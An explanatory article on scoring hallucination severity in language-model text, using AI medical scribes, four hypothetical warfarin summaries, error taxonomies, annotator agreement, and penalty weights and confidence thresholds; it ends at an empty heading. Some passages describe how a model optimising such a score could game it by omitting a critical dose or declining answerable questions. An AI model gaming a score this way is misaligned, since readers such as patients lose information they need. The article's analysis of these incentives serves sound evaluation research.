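# Scoring the severity of hallucinations and using the score as an objective for generated text

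## What a severity score adds to a hallucination rate

Hallucinations are false or unsupported statements in text written by large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The usual measure is a hallucination rate, the share of a text's statements that are hallucinations. A severity score instead gives each hallucination a penalty based on its kind and the harm it could do, then combines the penalties. Developers can use the score to compare models, pick the best of several drafts, or train a model to write better ones.

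A hallucination rate gives a serious error in a medical note the same weight as a wrong appointment time. Doctors in England use 27 AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. One scribe dropped the first word of the test result "null demyelination", so a patient heard of nerve damage that the test had not found. Another recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Each error is one wrong statement in a note that may otherwise be right. It is still unclear whether the tools do worse than people, according to Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), the patient watchdog's account of its own research.

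### False, or only unsupported

Whether a statement is a hallucination depends on what it is checked against. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a prompt that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. This is true in the real world but contradicts the prompt, so a researcher who studies summaries might call it a hallucination, while one who studies general questions might not. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to specify what it checks claims against (a document, a database, established facts) and how it settles conflicts between sources. The evaluation then labels each claim true, false or unknown.

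The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the term factuality hallucination for a conflict with world knowledge and faithfulness hallucination for a departure from the material given to the model. A text can depart from its source by contradicting it or by adding to it. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (Jing, Billa and Godbout, 2024) includes test cases of both kinds, made from a travel summary that correctly gave the price of a booking as 1,078.84 Canadian dollars. One version changed the price to 899.50. Another kept the correct price but compared it with the cost of a new iPhone 14, which may well be accurate but has no support in the source.

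The broad definition counts a statement in generated text as a hallucination if it is false or if the given source or evidence does not support it. Liu and colleagues count only false claims and put unknown ones in a separate category. The broad definition fits medical records better. An instruction to continue Prozac that nobody gave in the consultation is a fault in the note even if the patient does take Prozac.

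### Four drafts of one summary

In a hypothetical clinic visit, a doctor tells a patient to take 5 mg of warfarin, a blood thinner, once a day, and a language model writes four drafts of the visit summary. The unit of counting is the claim, a single checkable statement extracted from a text.

| Draft | Claims | What is wrong | Plain error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | One critical error: warfarin 50 mg instead of 5 mg | 10% |
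| B | 10 | Three minor errors: the weekday, the bus the patient took, which relative came along | 30% |
| C | 4 | No false claims, but no warfarin dose either | 0% |
| D | 30 | Draft A with its dose error, plus 20 true but trivial claims | 3.3% |

An overdose of a blood thinner can cause fatal bleeding, while a wrong bus number harms nobody. Yet draft A, which contains the 50 mg overdose, has one third the error rate of draft B. Draft D contains the same overdose and has an even lower rate, because its 20 extra claims (the clinic has a waiting room, the patient sat down) increase the total number of claims that the errors are divided by. Draft C has the lowest rate, although it omits the fact the patient most needs.

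People also make tenfold dosing errors. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* analysed 21 reports of medication errors in neonatal intensive care. Six involved a misplaced decimal point, and five of those led to ten times the intended infusion rate. AI scribes also get doses wrong, though usually by less. In the simulated medication histories of *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe recorded 46 of 2,160 items incorrectly. Eight of those errors concerned a drug's strength or form, including a 145 mg product entered as 160 mg.

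A severity score needs a penalty for each level of error. In the running example, a minor error adds 1 point, a major error 5 and a critical error 25. These weights are illustrative and aren't based on any measurement of harm. Even simply adding the penalties gives draft A 25 points and draft B 3, which reverses their order.

### How far the two measures diverge in practice

Ehud Reiter, who works on text generation, argues in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* that a system that hallucinates more than another may still be the better choice if fewer of its hallucinations do damage. For example, a false statement in a consultation summary that the patient is vomiting may lead to the wrong care, but the same false statement about the patient's wife would probably have no effect.

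The fullest count comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4 wrote 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations. Two clinicians checked every sentence, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained hallucinations, 84 of them major. The notes also omitted 1,712 relevant sentences from the transcripts, and 286 of these omissions were major. The 1.47% hallucination rate doesn't measure severity or include omissions. Hallucinations were much more likely than omissions to be major (44% against about 17%), but there were over three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

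The hallucination rate alone can also mislead a developer. One of the study's revised prompts produced slightly more hallucinations than the original, most of them minor, but fewer omissions, both major and minor. A developer who looked only at the hallucination rate would have kept the original prompt. The GPT-4 version dates from 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but developers could face a similar choice between prompts with any model.

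Models with the same error rate may also differ in how severe their errors are. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) put 10,000 factual questions to 21 openly available models and had AI judges score each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident fabrication). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 58.6%. But according to the slopes Wang fitted, each further point of severity towards the upper end of the scale made errors about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and about 13 times rarer for Ministral. On the AI judges' scores, 31 of the 210 pairs of models had similar error rates and clearly different slopes. However, the ranking of models by slope is fragile. When Wang merged the nine steps of the scale into five levels, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.16 with the old one. The finding that models with equal error rates can differ in severity is therefore more believable than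 any particular model's rank.

Few medical studies assess harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review in which one of 30 studies analysed the risk to patients.

### From a text to a number

The first half of the procedure is the same for a rate and for a severity score. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes a typical version. Software splits the text into sentences, and a language model lists the claims in each one. Each claim has to make sense by itself, so "the dose is 50 mg" must also name the drug. A search then finds documents and keeps the five most relevant passages as evidence, and a model judges each claim "true", "false" or "not known". Claims marked "not known" are left out of the count. For the clinic summary, the evidence would be the transcript of the visit, which gives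 the dose as 5 mg, so the checker would mark draft A's claim as false.

A model that does such checking is called a judge, as is a model that grades errors or scores whole answers. Computing a rate, as FActScore (an earlier method designed for biographies) does, requires only the verdicts.

For a severity score, the judge also assigns an error class (the kind of error) and a severity level. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), which tests AI-written scientific papers against the originals, combines several of these steps in its instructions to the judge. The judge labels each claim as supported, neutral or contradictory. A contradictory claim is major if it would mislead a reader, as a wrong number or a fabricated result would, and minor if the wording is imprecise or the rounding slightly off. Reasonable additions that the original lacks are labeled neutral and carry no penalty, so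 this evaluation is more lenient than the broad definition of hallucination.

A severity score also gives different kinds of mistakes different weights. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) deducts points for mistakes in evidence that a model extracts from fact-checking articles: 2.5 for an invented quote or document, 2 for an altered number, and 0.5 for a paraphrase that shifts the meaning. The total deduction for each kind of mistake is capped, so a text can lose at most 5 points for inventions, however many it contains.

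An aggregation rule then combines the penalties into one number. Among other things, the rule must define what counts as one error. If a wrong interest rate spoils three later claims in a financial report, a simple sum would penalize the same mistake several times. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on financial tasks, applies a single penalty to all claims that are wrong for the same reason. It also reports the hallucination rate separately from the quality score.

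People can also do the judging. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), a study at the University of California, Davis, asked physicians to review 356 notes that an AI scribe had drafted from their own visits. The physicians looked for misplaced information from the visit, omissions, hallucinations and bias, and rated each problem from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm). Each of the four components starts at 1 point and loses 0.2 for every step of severity, so a perfect note scores 4. The median score was 4, but 19 notes contained an error rated 4 or 5 for severity. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospital paperwork, cites these results as a reason not to infer the worst errors from an average. The same warning applies to severity scores averaged over many texts.

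### Choosing and training with the score

A developer can publish the score or use it to get better text. The easiest way to get better text is best-of-n, in which the model writes n drafts of the same text, the scorer grades them, and the developer keeps the draft with the best score. This doesn't change the model. If the scorer graded the four clinic summaries by plain error rate, best-of-n would return draft C, which omits the dose. Without draft C, it would return draft D, which gives ten times the dose. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a closely related method as a baseline. They generated eight responses to each prompt, kept the one with the highest share of correct claims, and trained the model to imitate it.

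Reinforcement learning changes the model more directly. The model writes answers, a scorer gives each a number called the reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Chen and colleagues also used. It samples several answers to the same prompt, compares each reward with the group's average, and makes answers more or less likely depending on whether they score above or below it. A further term keeps the model from drifting far from its starting point. Some rewards already include severity. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026), which deals with models that interpret images of the Earth's surface, uses a reward that depends partly on the most severe type of hallucination in an answer, with an extra deduction when there are several types.

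Both uses put more weight on the score than a published ranking does, and much of the score is a matter of choice. Severity could mean the kind of error or the harm it causes, and the same wrong number may be harmless in one note and deadly in another. Someone also has to set the weights. In *ParseBench-2*, a test of software that extracts text and tables from documents, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call their own scheme "expert judgment, not a measurement". They store the detected errors separately from the penalties, so users who disagree can substitute their own penalties and recompute the score. The aggregation rule can also undo careful ratings. A wrong dose in the treatment plan, which the Davis physicians rated 4, takes 0.8 points off a note, the same as four problems of severity 1 together, one in each component. A model trained on the score may learn to avoid the penalty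 for a wrong dose either by writing the correct dose or by leaving the dose out.

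## Kinds of error and degrees of severity

A wrong number and an invented quotation are different kinds of error, and either can be trivial or disastrous. A severity score therefore needs both an error class (such as contradiction, fabrication, wrong number or omission) and a separate severity level for each error. If the class determined the level, a developer could penalize every wrong number equally without considering its possible consequences.

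Reiter's example of the vomiting patient and the vomiting wife shows the problem with that shortcut, because the two false statements belong to the same class but differ in severity. How much they differ depends on the consultation. *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis et al., 2022) describes a mock consultation about diarrhoea that began soon after a takeaway meal. The patient mentioned that one child had vomited, but the doctor's own note recorded that the wife and children were all vomiting. The study's lead clinician judged the mistake non-critical. Yet illness in the household can point a doctor towards food poisoning or an infection, so the wife's health matters more here than it would in a consultation about a sprained ankle.

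### How well the class predicts the severity

Translation researchers have useful figures on kinds of error and their severity. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for judging translations, raters mark each error and record its category and severity separately. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators apply MQM to machine and human translations of news. The translators rated real mistakes in translation or grammar as major, smaller imperfections as minor, and matters of taste as neutral.

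Errors of the same class were much more often major in Chinese-to-English translation than in English-to-German. Among mistranslations, 71.5% were major in Chinese-to-English and 27.2% in English-to-German. Among omissions, the shares were 61.3% and 13.4%. The raters were native speakers of the target language, so different people presumably judged the two pairs, and part of the gap may come from differences in how they rate severity.

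An error's class is still a good first guess at its severity. In both language pairs, accuracy errors were major far more often than fluency errors (24.2% against 1.8% into German, and 69.3% against 10.5% from Chinese). Punctuation errors were almost never major, although Freitag and colleagues note that removing the comma from "Let's eat, grandma" changes the meaning. A scorer that used class alone would rarely misjudge punctuation errors, but it would misjudge more than a quarter of mistranslations, even if it gave them the more common severity level for each language pair.

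### What existing schemes count as severe

Many schemes classify a claim by its relation to a source. *VeriFact* (2025), which compares clinical text with a patient's health record, labels claims as supported, not supported or not addressed. In a medical note, a claim the source never addresses can be worse than one that contradicts it. Draft B of the clinic summary gives the wrong weekday, which contradicts the transcript but harms nobody. An invented instruction to keep taking Prozac would not contradict the transcript if nobody mentioned the drug, but a patient might follow it.

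Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, made an early attempt to grade hallucinations as well as classify them. They collected 75,000 passages from 15 models and distinguished six types: wrong numbers, wrongly expanded acronyms, invented people, invented quotations, wrong places and mixed-up historical periods. They also defined three degrees of severity. A mild hallucination has only a superficial impact, a moderate one introduces fictitious or irrelevant facts, and an alarming one departs radically from the topic of the prompt.

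The types and degrees do not fit together well. Rawte and colleagues call wrong numbers a mild category, but they label their own example moderate. In that example, a model wrote that Twitter was cutting roughly 600 jobs when the true figure was 200. A tenfold overdose of warfarin would also fall into the mild category. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), which applied the taxonomy to AI tools that answer questions about documents, found hallucinations that fitted none of its categories. The meaning of "alarming" also changed from a departure from the topic to a fundamental distortion or complete fabrication.

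Other papers define severity differently. *HALAS* (2026), a study of speech recognition, grades invented words by how much they change the meaning. *Tone Matters* (2026), which tests models that interpret images, grades unsupported content by how confident and specific it is.

| Scheme | What makes an error more severe | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Jing and colleagues | More of the text lacks support in the source | 5 (best) to 1 (worst) |
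| Rawte and colleagues | The content strays further from the topic | Mild, moderate, alarming |
| *HALAS* | The meaning changes more | Minor, moderate, severe |
| *Tone Matters* | The unsupported content is more confident and specific | 1 to 5 |
| Freitag and colleagues | It is a real mistake, not an imperfection or a matter of taste | Neutral, minor, major |
| Moramarco and colleagues | It could make the doctor legally liable | Critical or not |
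| Asgari and colleagues | It could change diagnosis or treatment | Minor, major |

Scores from different rows are not comparable. Draft A, with its 50 mg dose and nine correct claims, would probably score fairly well on Jing and colleagues' scale because the source supports most of the text. A clinician using the scale in the last row would label the same dose a major error.

### Grading errors by harm to the patient

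Asgari and colleagues built the most detailed of these schemes. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, most of them mock consultations, and changed the prompt or another part of the procedure between experiments. They recruited 50 doctors to check the notes. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company that used some of the tested prompts in its product.

The 191 hallucinations fell into four classes: 82 fabrications, 56 negations (denials of a relevant fact), 33 contextual errors (mixing of unrelated topics) and 20 errors of causality (guesses at a cause that nobody stated). Asgari and colleagues worry most about negations. A negation can contradict what the doctor and patient said, and someone who reads the note later without having heard the conversation may be unable to tell which version is true.

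Severity also varied with where the error occurred in the note. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, which often contains instructions to colleagues and patients. Of the major omissions, however, 55% concerned the patient's current problem, 35% concerned medical, medication, family or social history, and only 10% concerned explanations and plans.

The team separated major from minor errors, then rated the clinical risk of the major ones by combining possible harm with likelihood. The five-level harm scale runs from brief upset or minor injury to the death of several patients. Likelihood depends on how often such errors occur across the notes, from under 1% to over 90%.

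The combined rating helps a company decide whether a product is safe enough to release, but it is a poor way to grade a single draft. The 50 mg dose in draft A is just as dangerous even if the model rarely makes such mistakes. A score that adds up penalties over many texts already accounts for frequency, because common errors are penalized more often. The scale of possible harm is the part of the framework that is useful for scoring text.

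The experiments also show that class and severity can change separately. Over one series of revised prompts, major omissions in 25 notes fell from 61 to 0 and minor omissions from 130 to 54, while hallucinations fell only from 4 to 3. In another experiment, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript and wrote the note from that list, and major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and minor ones from 5 to 29 compared with an earlier prompt. With only 25 notes per experiment, the exact numbers are uncertain.

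### The sentence, the reader and the setting

Severity could be a property of the sentence, of what the reader is likely to do because of it, or of the setting in which people use the text. All three give the same answer in easy cases, but they differ when, for example, the reader already knows the truth.

Suppose the patient has taken 5 mg of warfarin for years and recognises "50 mg" as a slip. Judged as a sentence, the error is still critical. Judged by what this patient will do, it is almost harmless. But a pharmacist or another doctor may also read the summary and not know the usual dose. Asgari and colleagues avoid the problem by grading each error as if nobody corrects it. This is sensible for a medical record, which has many readers, although it overstates the harm to expect where readers check carefully. It helps to keep two quantities apart:

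expected harm from an error = probability that a reader acts on it × harm if the reader does

The severity level then describes the second quantity, and the patient's knowledge affects only the first.

A hedge also lowers the probability that a reader acts on an error. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in detecting hallucinations, annotators labelled an invented claim presented as fact a hallucination, but a wrong answer that expressed uncertainty only an error. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, argue that the usual taxonomies classify only the text and not its relation to the reader, so a hedged falsehood that a reader notices and discounts gets the same label as a confident one that the reader acts on. They cite experiments in which people relied too much on confidently worded wrong answers and adjusted their reliance when a model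 expressed uncertainty.

Under the broad definition, "the dose may be 50 mg" is still a hallucination, because nothing in the consultation supports it. The hedge may justify a lower severity level, since it could prompt a pharmacist to check. A judge can take the hedge into account because, unlike the patient's prior knowledge, it is in the text. The reduction should be small for a drug dose, because some readers will ignore the "may".

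The severity of a fabricated citation for a true claim depends on the setting. If a patient leaflet correctly warns that warfarin can cause bleeding but cites a study that does not exist, the patient still gets good advice, and the main damage is that nobody can check the source. In a court filing, a fabricated citation is serious because the argument depends on the precedent. Rawte and colleagues mention a lawyer who used ChatGPT to prepare a filing that cited an invented case, after which the judge considered sanctions. A checker also has to split the leaflet's sentence into a claim about bleeding and a claim about the study, or risk missing that the second is false.

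Some misleading sentences contain no false claim. Reiter gives an example from a basketball report: "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. Reiter would call any statement a hallucination if it leads readers to believe something untrue. A judge that checks each claim separately would mark both sentences as supported and so would never score their severity.

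An omission belongs to an error class that can be critical, but it isn't a hallucination under the broad definition because it gives a judge no statement to check. Draft C, for example, leaves out the warfarin dose, and a patient who relies on the draft might guess it. In *Beyond Facts*, Hao, Yu and You (2025) use a wider definition that includes neglecting part of a request as a form of hallucination. In their example, a user asks for explorers from Spain who sailed around the world, and the model lists Ferdinand Magellan while noting that he was born in Portugal and sailed under the Spanish flag. They classify the answer as hallucinated even though they regard its facts as accurate. Their method breaks each request into mandatory, important and optional requirements, so the severity of an omission depends on what the user asked for.

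Omissions are simpler to score in a translation than in a summary, because the original text shows what the translation should contain. In the guidelines that *Error Span Annotation* (2024) reproduces, annotators mark a placeholder word when something is missing and give the omission a severity like any other error. A summary is supposed to leave things out, so someone has to decide what it should include before its omissions can be scored.

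In *Consultation Checklists* (Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues, 2022), a clinician listens to the consultation and lists every fact in advance, marking each as critical, non-critical or irrelevant. A cough is critical if the doctor suspects a chest infection, while the people the patient lives with are non-critical and the death of a pet is irrelevant. For an incorrect statement in the generated note, the evaluator considers how it might affect the clinician who uses the note.

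The most workable approach is to grade an error by what a typical reader in the intended setting might do because of it, assuming that nobody catches it first. This covers omissions and misleading truths as well as false statements. Under this approach, a general-purpose scale cannot settle the worst cases. Freitag and colleagues dropped the "critical" level that many versions of MQM include, because its definition often depends on the context and they expected raters to find the line between major and critical highly subjective.

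### How far annotators agree

Severity levels are of little use if two careful people assign different levels to the same error. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A common minimum for alpha is 0.667.

In a study by Savkov and colleagues, three clinicians used the checklists to judge 904 items in 20 generated notes. They agreed more on whether an item was correct (alpha 0.672) than on how important it was (alpha 0.522). Agreement on importance ranged from 0.387 to 0.697 depending on the pair of clinicians. The size of the gap between correctness and importance is only approximate, because the researchers calculated alpha differently for the three levels of importance than for the choice between correct and incorrect.

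Translation shows a similar gap. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that the overlap between human annotators' marks, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.51 for the position of errors, 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. The figures for major and minor errors include disagreement about where the errors are, because annotators can't agree on the severity of a passage unless they both mark it.

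Agreement on the error class can be just as poor. In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), seven annotators with medical training judged AI answers about 20 published case reports. Their labels overlapped by 0.272 for the type of hallucination and 0.347 for the clinical risk, where 1 would mean identical labels. One annotator objected that an AI-written timeline left out a gastric bypass that was important for the diagnosis. For the same timeline, a second annotator objected to the timing of the patient's doctor visits, and a third to findings in the wrong place.

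How well people agree that an error exists depends mainly on what they check against. In *Halluscoring 2026*, two annotators compared answers with verified correct ones, and kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98. Agreement was lower for medical summaries. *CARE* (2026), which tests a safety check for such summaries, had two clinicians mark hallucinated sentences. In one set of 465 sentences, one clinician marked 32 and the other 28, and they agreed on 24 (kappa 0.79). In another set of 228 sentences, they marked 12 and 6 and agreed on only 4 (kappa 0.42). A precise severity level adds little when people disagree this much about whether there is an error.

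Annotators find it especially hard to agree on omissions when they have no shared list of what the text should contain. In 20 excerpts from consultations, *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation* (2023) found a kappa of 0.46 for hallucinations but 0.29 for critical omissions. Moramarco and colleagues, whose five doctors worked from recordings, found an alpha of 0.541 for the number of incorrect statements and 0.374 for the number of omissions. They attribute part of the disagreement to style, since some doctors write down everything and others only the most important facts.

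The checklists largely solve this problem. With them, alpha for the number of missing items was 0.969, although the notes and clinicians differed from those in the earlier study. However, a clinician needs about an hour to prepare the list for a ten-minute consultation. Evaluators must also still judge the severity of each error themselves, as the lower agreement on importance shows.

Some raters are also consistently stricter than others. Freitag and colleagues had six translators judge Chinese-to-English translations. The strictest gave an average of 6.27 penalty points per segment and the most lenient 3.50, though each judged roughly the same amount of output from every system. They averaged three raters' scores for each segment, which reduces the influence of any one rater but triples the rating work.

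## What the weights mean and where they come from

Once raters have sorted the errors in a text by severity, someone has to choose a weight for each severity level, which is the number of penalty points that each error at that level adds. If minor errors have a weight of 1 and major errors a weight of 5, a text with one major error gets the same score as a text with five minor ones. Anyone who would clearly prefer one of those texts to the other disagrees with the weights.

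In the running example, draft A has one critical error (the 50 mg dose) and draft B has three minor ones. If a minor error subtracts 1 point and a critical error subtracts c points, draft A loses c points and draft B loses 3. Draft A scores worse if c is above 3, but if c is below 3, the summary with the overdose scores better than the one with the wrong weekday, bus and relative. Few clinicians would set c that low, and weights of 10 and 25 rank these two drafts the same way. The choice between 10 and 25 would matter for a draft with 20 minor errors, which scores better than draft A if c is 25 and worse if c is 10.

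### How sure a model should be

A weight also implies how confident a model should be before it states something. Suppose a true claim earns 1 point, a false claim costs w points and leaving the claim out earns nothing. If the claim has probability p of being true, the expected score for stating it is

p − w(1 − p)

Including a claim raises the expected score only if p, the probability that the claim is correct, is greater than w/(1 + w), where w is the claim's weight. The threshold is 0.50 for a weight of 1, 0.83 for a weight of 5 and 0.96 for a weight of 25. A model that maximizes its expected score would therefore include the bus number if it is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong, but would give the warfarin dose only if it is at least 96% sure.

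The point awarded for a true claim matters because penalties alone don't discourage omission. The running example so far has only penalties, so draft C, which leaves out the dose, gets a perfect score of 0, as would a blank page.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) does the same calculation in the other direction, starting with a confidence threshold t and setting the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t) points. A correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 90% gives 9. Some exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties, but most AI tests do not. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper lists, one gives partial credit for "I don't know" and nine give none, so a model can only gain by guessing on those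 nine.

They also want the instructions for each question to state the threshold. A model can then adjust how readily it answers, so the same model could do best at every threshold. If the threshold is hidden, a bold model beats a cautious one only when the penalty for wrong answers is small, and nobody can say which is better in general.

Models seem to respond to such instructions. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) scores eight recent models on two families of problems, half of them valid and half flawed. Solving a valid problem earns 1 point, while a wrong answer or accepting a flawed problem loses 9. Replying "cannot solve" earns nothing. In 12 of the 16 comparisons, models scored higher with a prompt that stated this rule than with another prompt. On one family, Claude Opus 4.8 rose from −109 to 18, the highest possible score.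 But Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 18 to 10 on the same family, so it must have given no answer to eight valid problems that it had solved with the other prompt.

There is also a case for not telling the model the scoring rule. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests products that look up documents before they answer, deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only above 80% confidence. It gives the products only the questions, to measure how readily they decline to answer in normal use. That is more relevant to a customer choosing between them, whereas stating the threshold shows how well a model can adjust to it.

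| Cost of a false claim | Stating it pays above | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Ordinary accuracy tests |
| 1 | 50% | Minor error in the running example |
| 4 | 80% | *Why RAGs Hallucinate* |
| 5 | 83% | Major error in the running example |
| 9 | 90% | *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* |
| 25 | 96% | Critical error in the running example |

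The thresholds work as intended only if the model's confidence matches its chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this caveat about an equivalent rule, in which a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. At a threshold of 85%, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. A model that is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 99% will still answer, and will lose points on average. A practical advantage of this version is that no answer can lose more than 1 point. With Kalai and colleagues' version, a wrong answer at a 99% threshold loses 99 points, so a few such questions could determine the average for a whole test.

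A developer can also avoid choosing a single threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the model state its confidence with each answer. For any threshold, the answer counts if the stated confidence reaches the threshold and otherwise counts as a refusal. Averaging the score over all thresholds then rewards the model most when its stated confidence equals its real chance of being right. If every threshold from 0 to 1 counts equally, the rule in the previous paragraph becomes, apart from a constant factor,

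score = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence scores −0.90, and one given with 20% confidence scores −0.04. This is a good way to reward honest confidence, but it treats a wrong dose and a wrong bus number alike, so it doesn't remove the need for severity weights.

### When the dangerous fact is the one the reader needs

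High thresholds for severe errors can favor leaving out important information. Suppose the model is 95% sure of a patient's warfarin dose and 60% sure of the number of the bus they took. Stating the dose has an expected score of 0.95 − 25 × 0.05 = −0.30, and stating the bus number has an expected score of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. The summary with the best expected score would therefore include the bus number and omit the warfarin dose.

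The cause is that the scheme gives wrong doses a high penalty but gives correct doses the same single point as any other true claim. One remedy is a larger reward for facts the reader needs. If a correct dose earned 25 points, the threshold would drop to 0.50. Another is to charge for the omission. If leaving out the claim costs m points, stating it pays when

p > (w − m)/(1 + w)

With a penalty of 5 for the missing dose, the threshold falls from 0.96 to 0.77. With a penalty of 25, it falls to zero, and the model scores best by guessing the dose, however unlikely the guess is to be right. The penalty for a missing dose should therefore be greater than zero but smaller than the penalty for a wrong one. The score should also distinguish leaving the dose out without comment from noting that it was unclear in the recording, since a patient who reads that note will know to ask.

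### One weight for every wrong answer

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, shows how much a single weight can affect a ranking. In the first version, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*, models answered 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, without search tools. A second model graded each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is

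100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) / all questions

A wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds, which puts the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. Partial answers and refusals score zero. When the test came out, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have ranked fourth.

The test also reports a hallucination rate, unusually defined as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. This measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%, which gives main scores of about −10 for GPT-5 and about 0 for Grok 4.

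The prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident and that no answer is better than a wrong one. It doesn't specify how confident, and many people would set the threshold above 50%. A model that declines to answer when it is 60% sure follows the instruction sensibly but gives up an expected 0.2 points on each such question.

Scores have since risen a lot, even though the company removed questions that had become too easy. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Claude Fable 5.2 leads in late 2026 with a main score of 67 and 79% correct answers, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second by share of correct answers. Google's models guess much less. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, with 58% correct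 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so under 5% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Argon scored 46, with 48% correct and about 2% wrong.

Fable's lead depends on the weight. It answers about 21 more questions per hundred correctly than Carbon but also gets about 7 more wrong, so the two would tie if each wrong answer lost about 3 points. At 5 points, Fable would score about 19, and both Gemini models would score between 35 and 38. At 25 points, Fable would score below −200, far worse than if it refused every question. These figures are based on rounded percentages and on how the models answer now. If the prompt announced a penalty of 5, Fable might withhold its more doubtful answers and score much higher than 19.

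The company also uses a second exchange rate. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the share of correct answers a weight of 10% in an overall index of model ability, and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. On the rounded figures, Fable would get about 10.0 of these 15 points and Carbon about 10.3, although Fable leads by 13 on the test's main score.

The exchange rate in the index isn't constant, because a correct answer also reduces the denominator of the hallucination rate. If Fable learned the answers to enough of the questions it now declines to raise its share of correct answers from 79% to 80%, its hallucination rate would also rise, from about 57% to 60%, with no new errors. Its total would fall slightly, from 10.04 to 10.00. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer avoids this problem.

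Both formulas penalize guessing, but they give a wrong answer about a drug the same penalty as one about a software library. A severity score also needs a reason for penalizing some errors more than others.

### Tuning the weights for stable rankings

The most widely copied reason for choosing particular weights comes from translation and has little to do with harm. Freitag and colleagues fixed the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights for a major error from 1 to 10, the value the MQM guidelines recommended. For each setting, they repeatedly resampled the data and checked whether the ranking of translation systems stayed the same. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart.

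They made two exceptions. Minor punctuation errors have a weight of only 0.1, since they rarely affect the meaning and software can easily correct them. A passage too garbled for raters to pick out individual errors gets 25, the same as five major errors. Raters mark at most five errors in a passage, so 25 is also the worst possible score. The running example also uses 1, 5 and 25, but its 25 stands for a dangerous error in a text that may otherwise read well.

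The tuning shows that a weight of 5 for major errors worked well for comparing news translations in two language pairs. It doesn't show that a major error is five times as bad as a minor one, and a different weight might work better for other texts. The choice hardly matters when translations differ greatly in quality. When scores are recalculated from the study's averages, the human translations stay ahead of all the machine translations at any major weight from 1 to 10. But the choice can change the ranking of close competitors. In Chinese-to-English translation, the THUNLP system made slightly fewer minor errors than the OPPO system but more major ones. OPPO's system ranks higher at a weight of 5, but THUNLP's ranks higher at weights below about 1.5.

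### Fitting the weights to expert opinion

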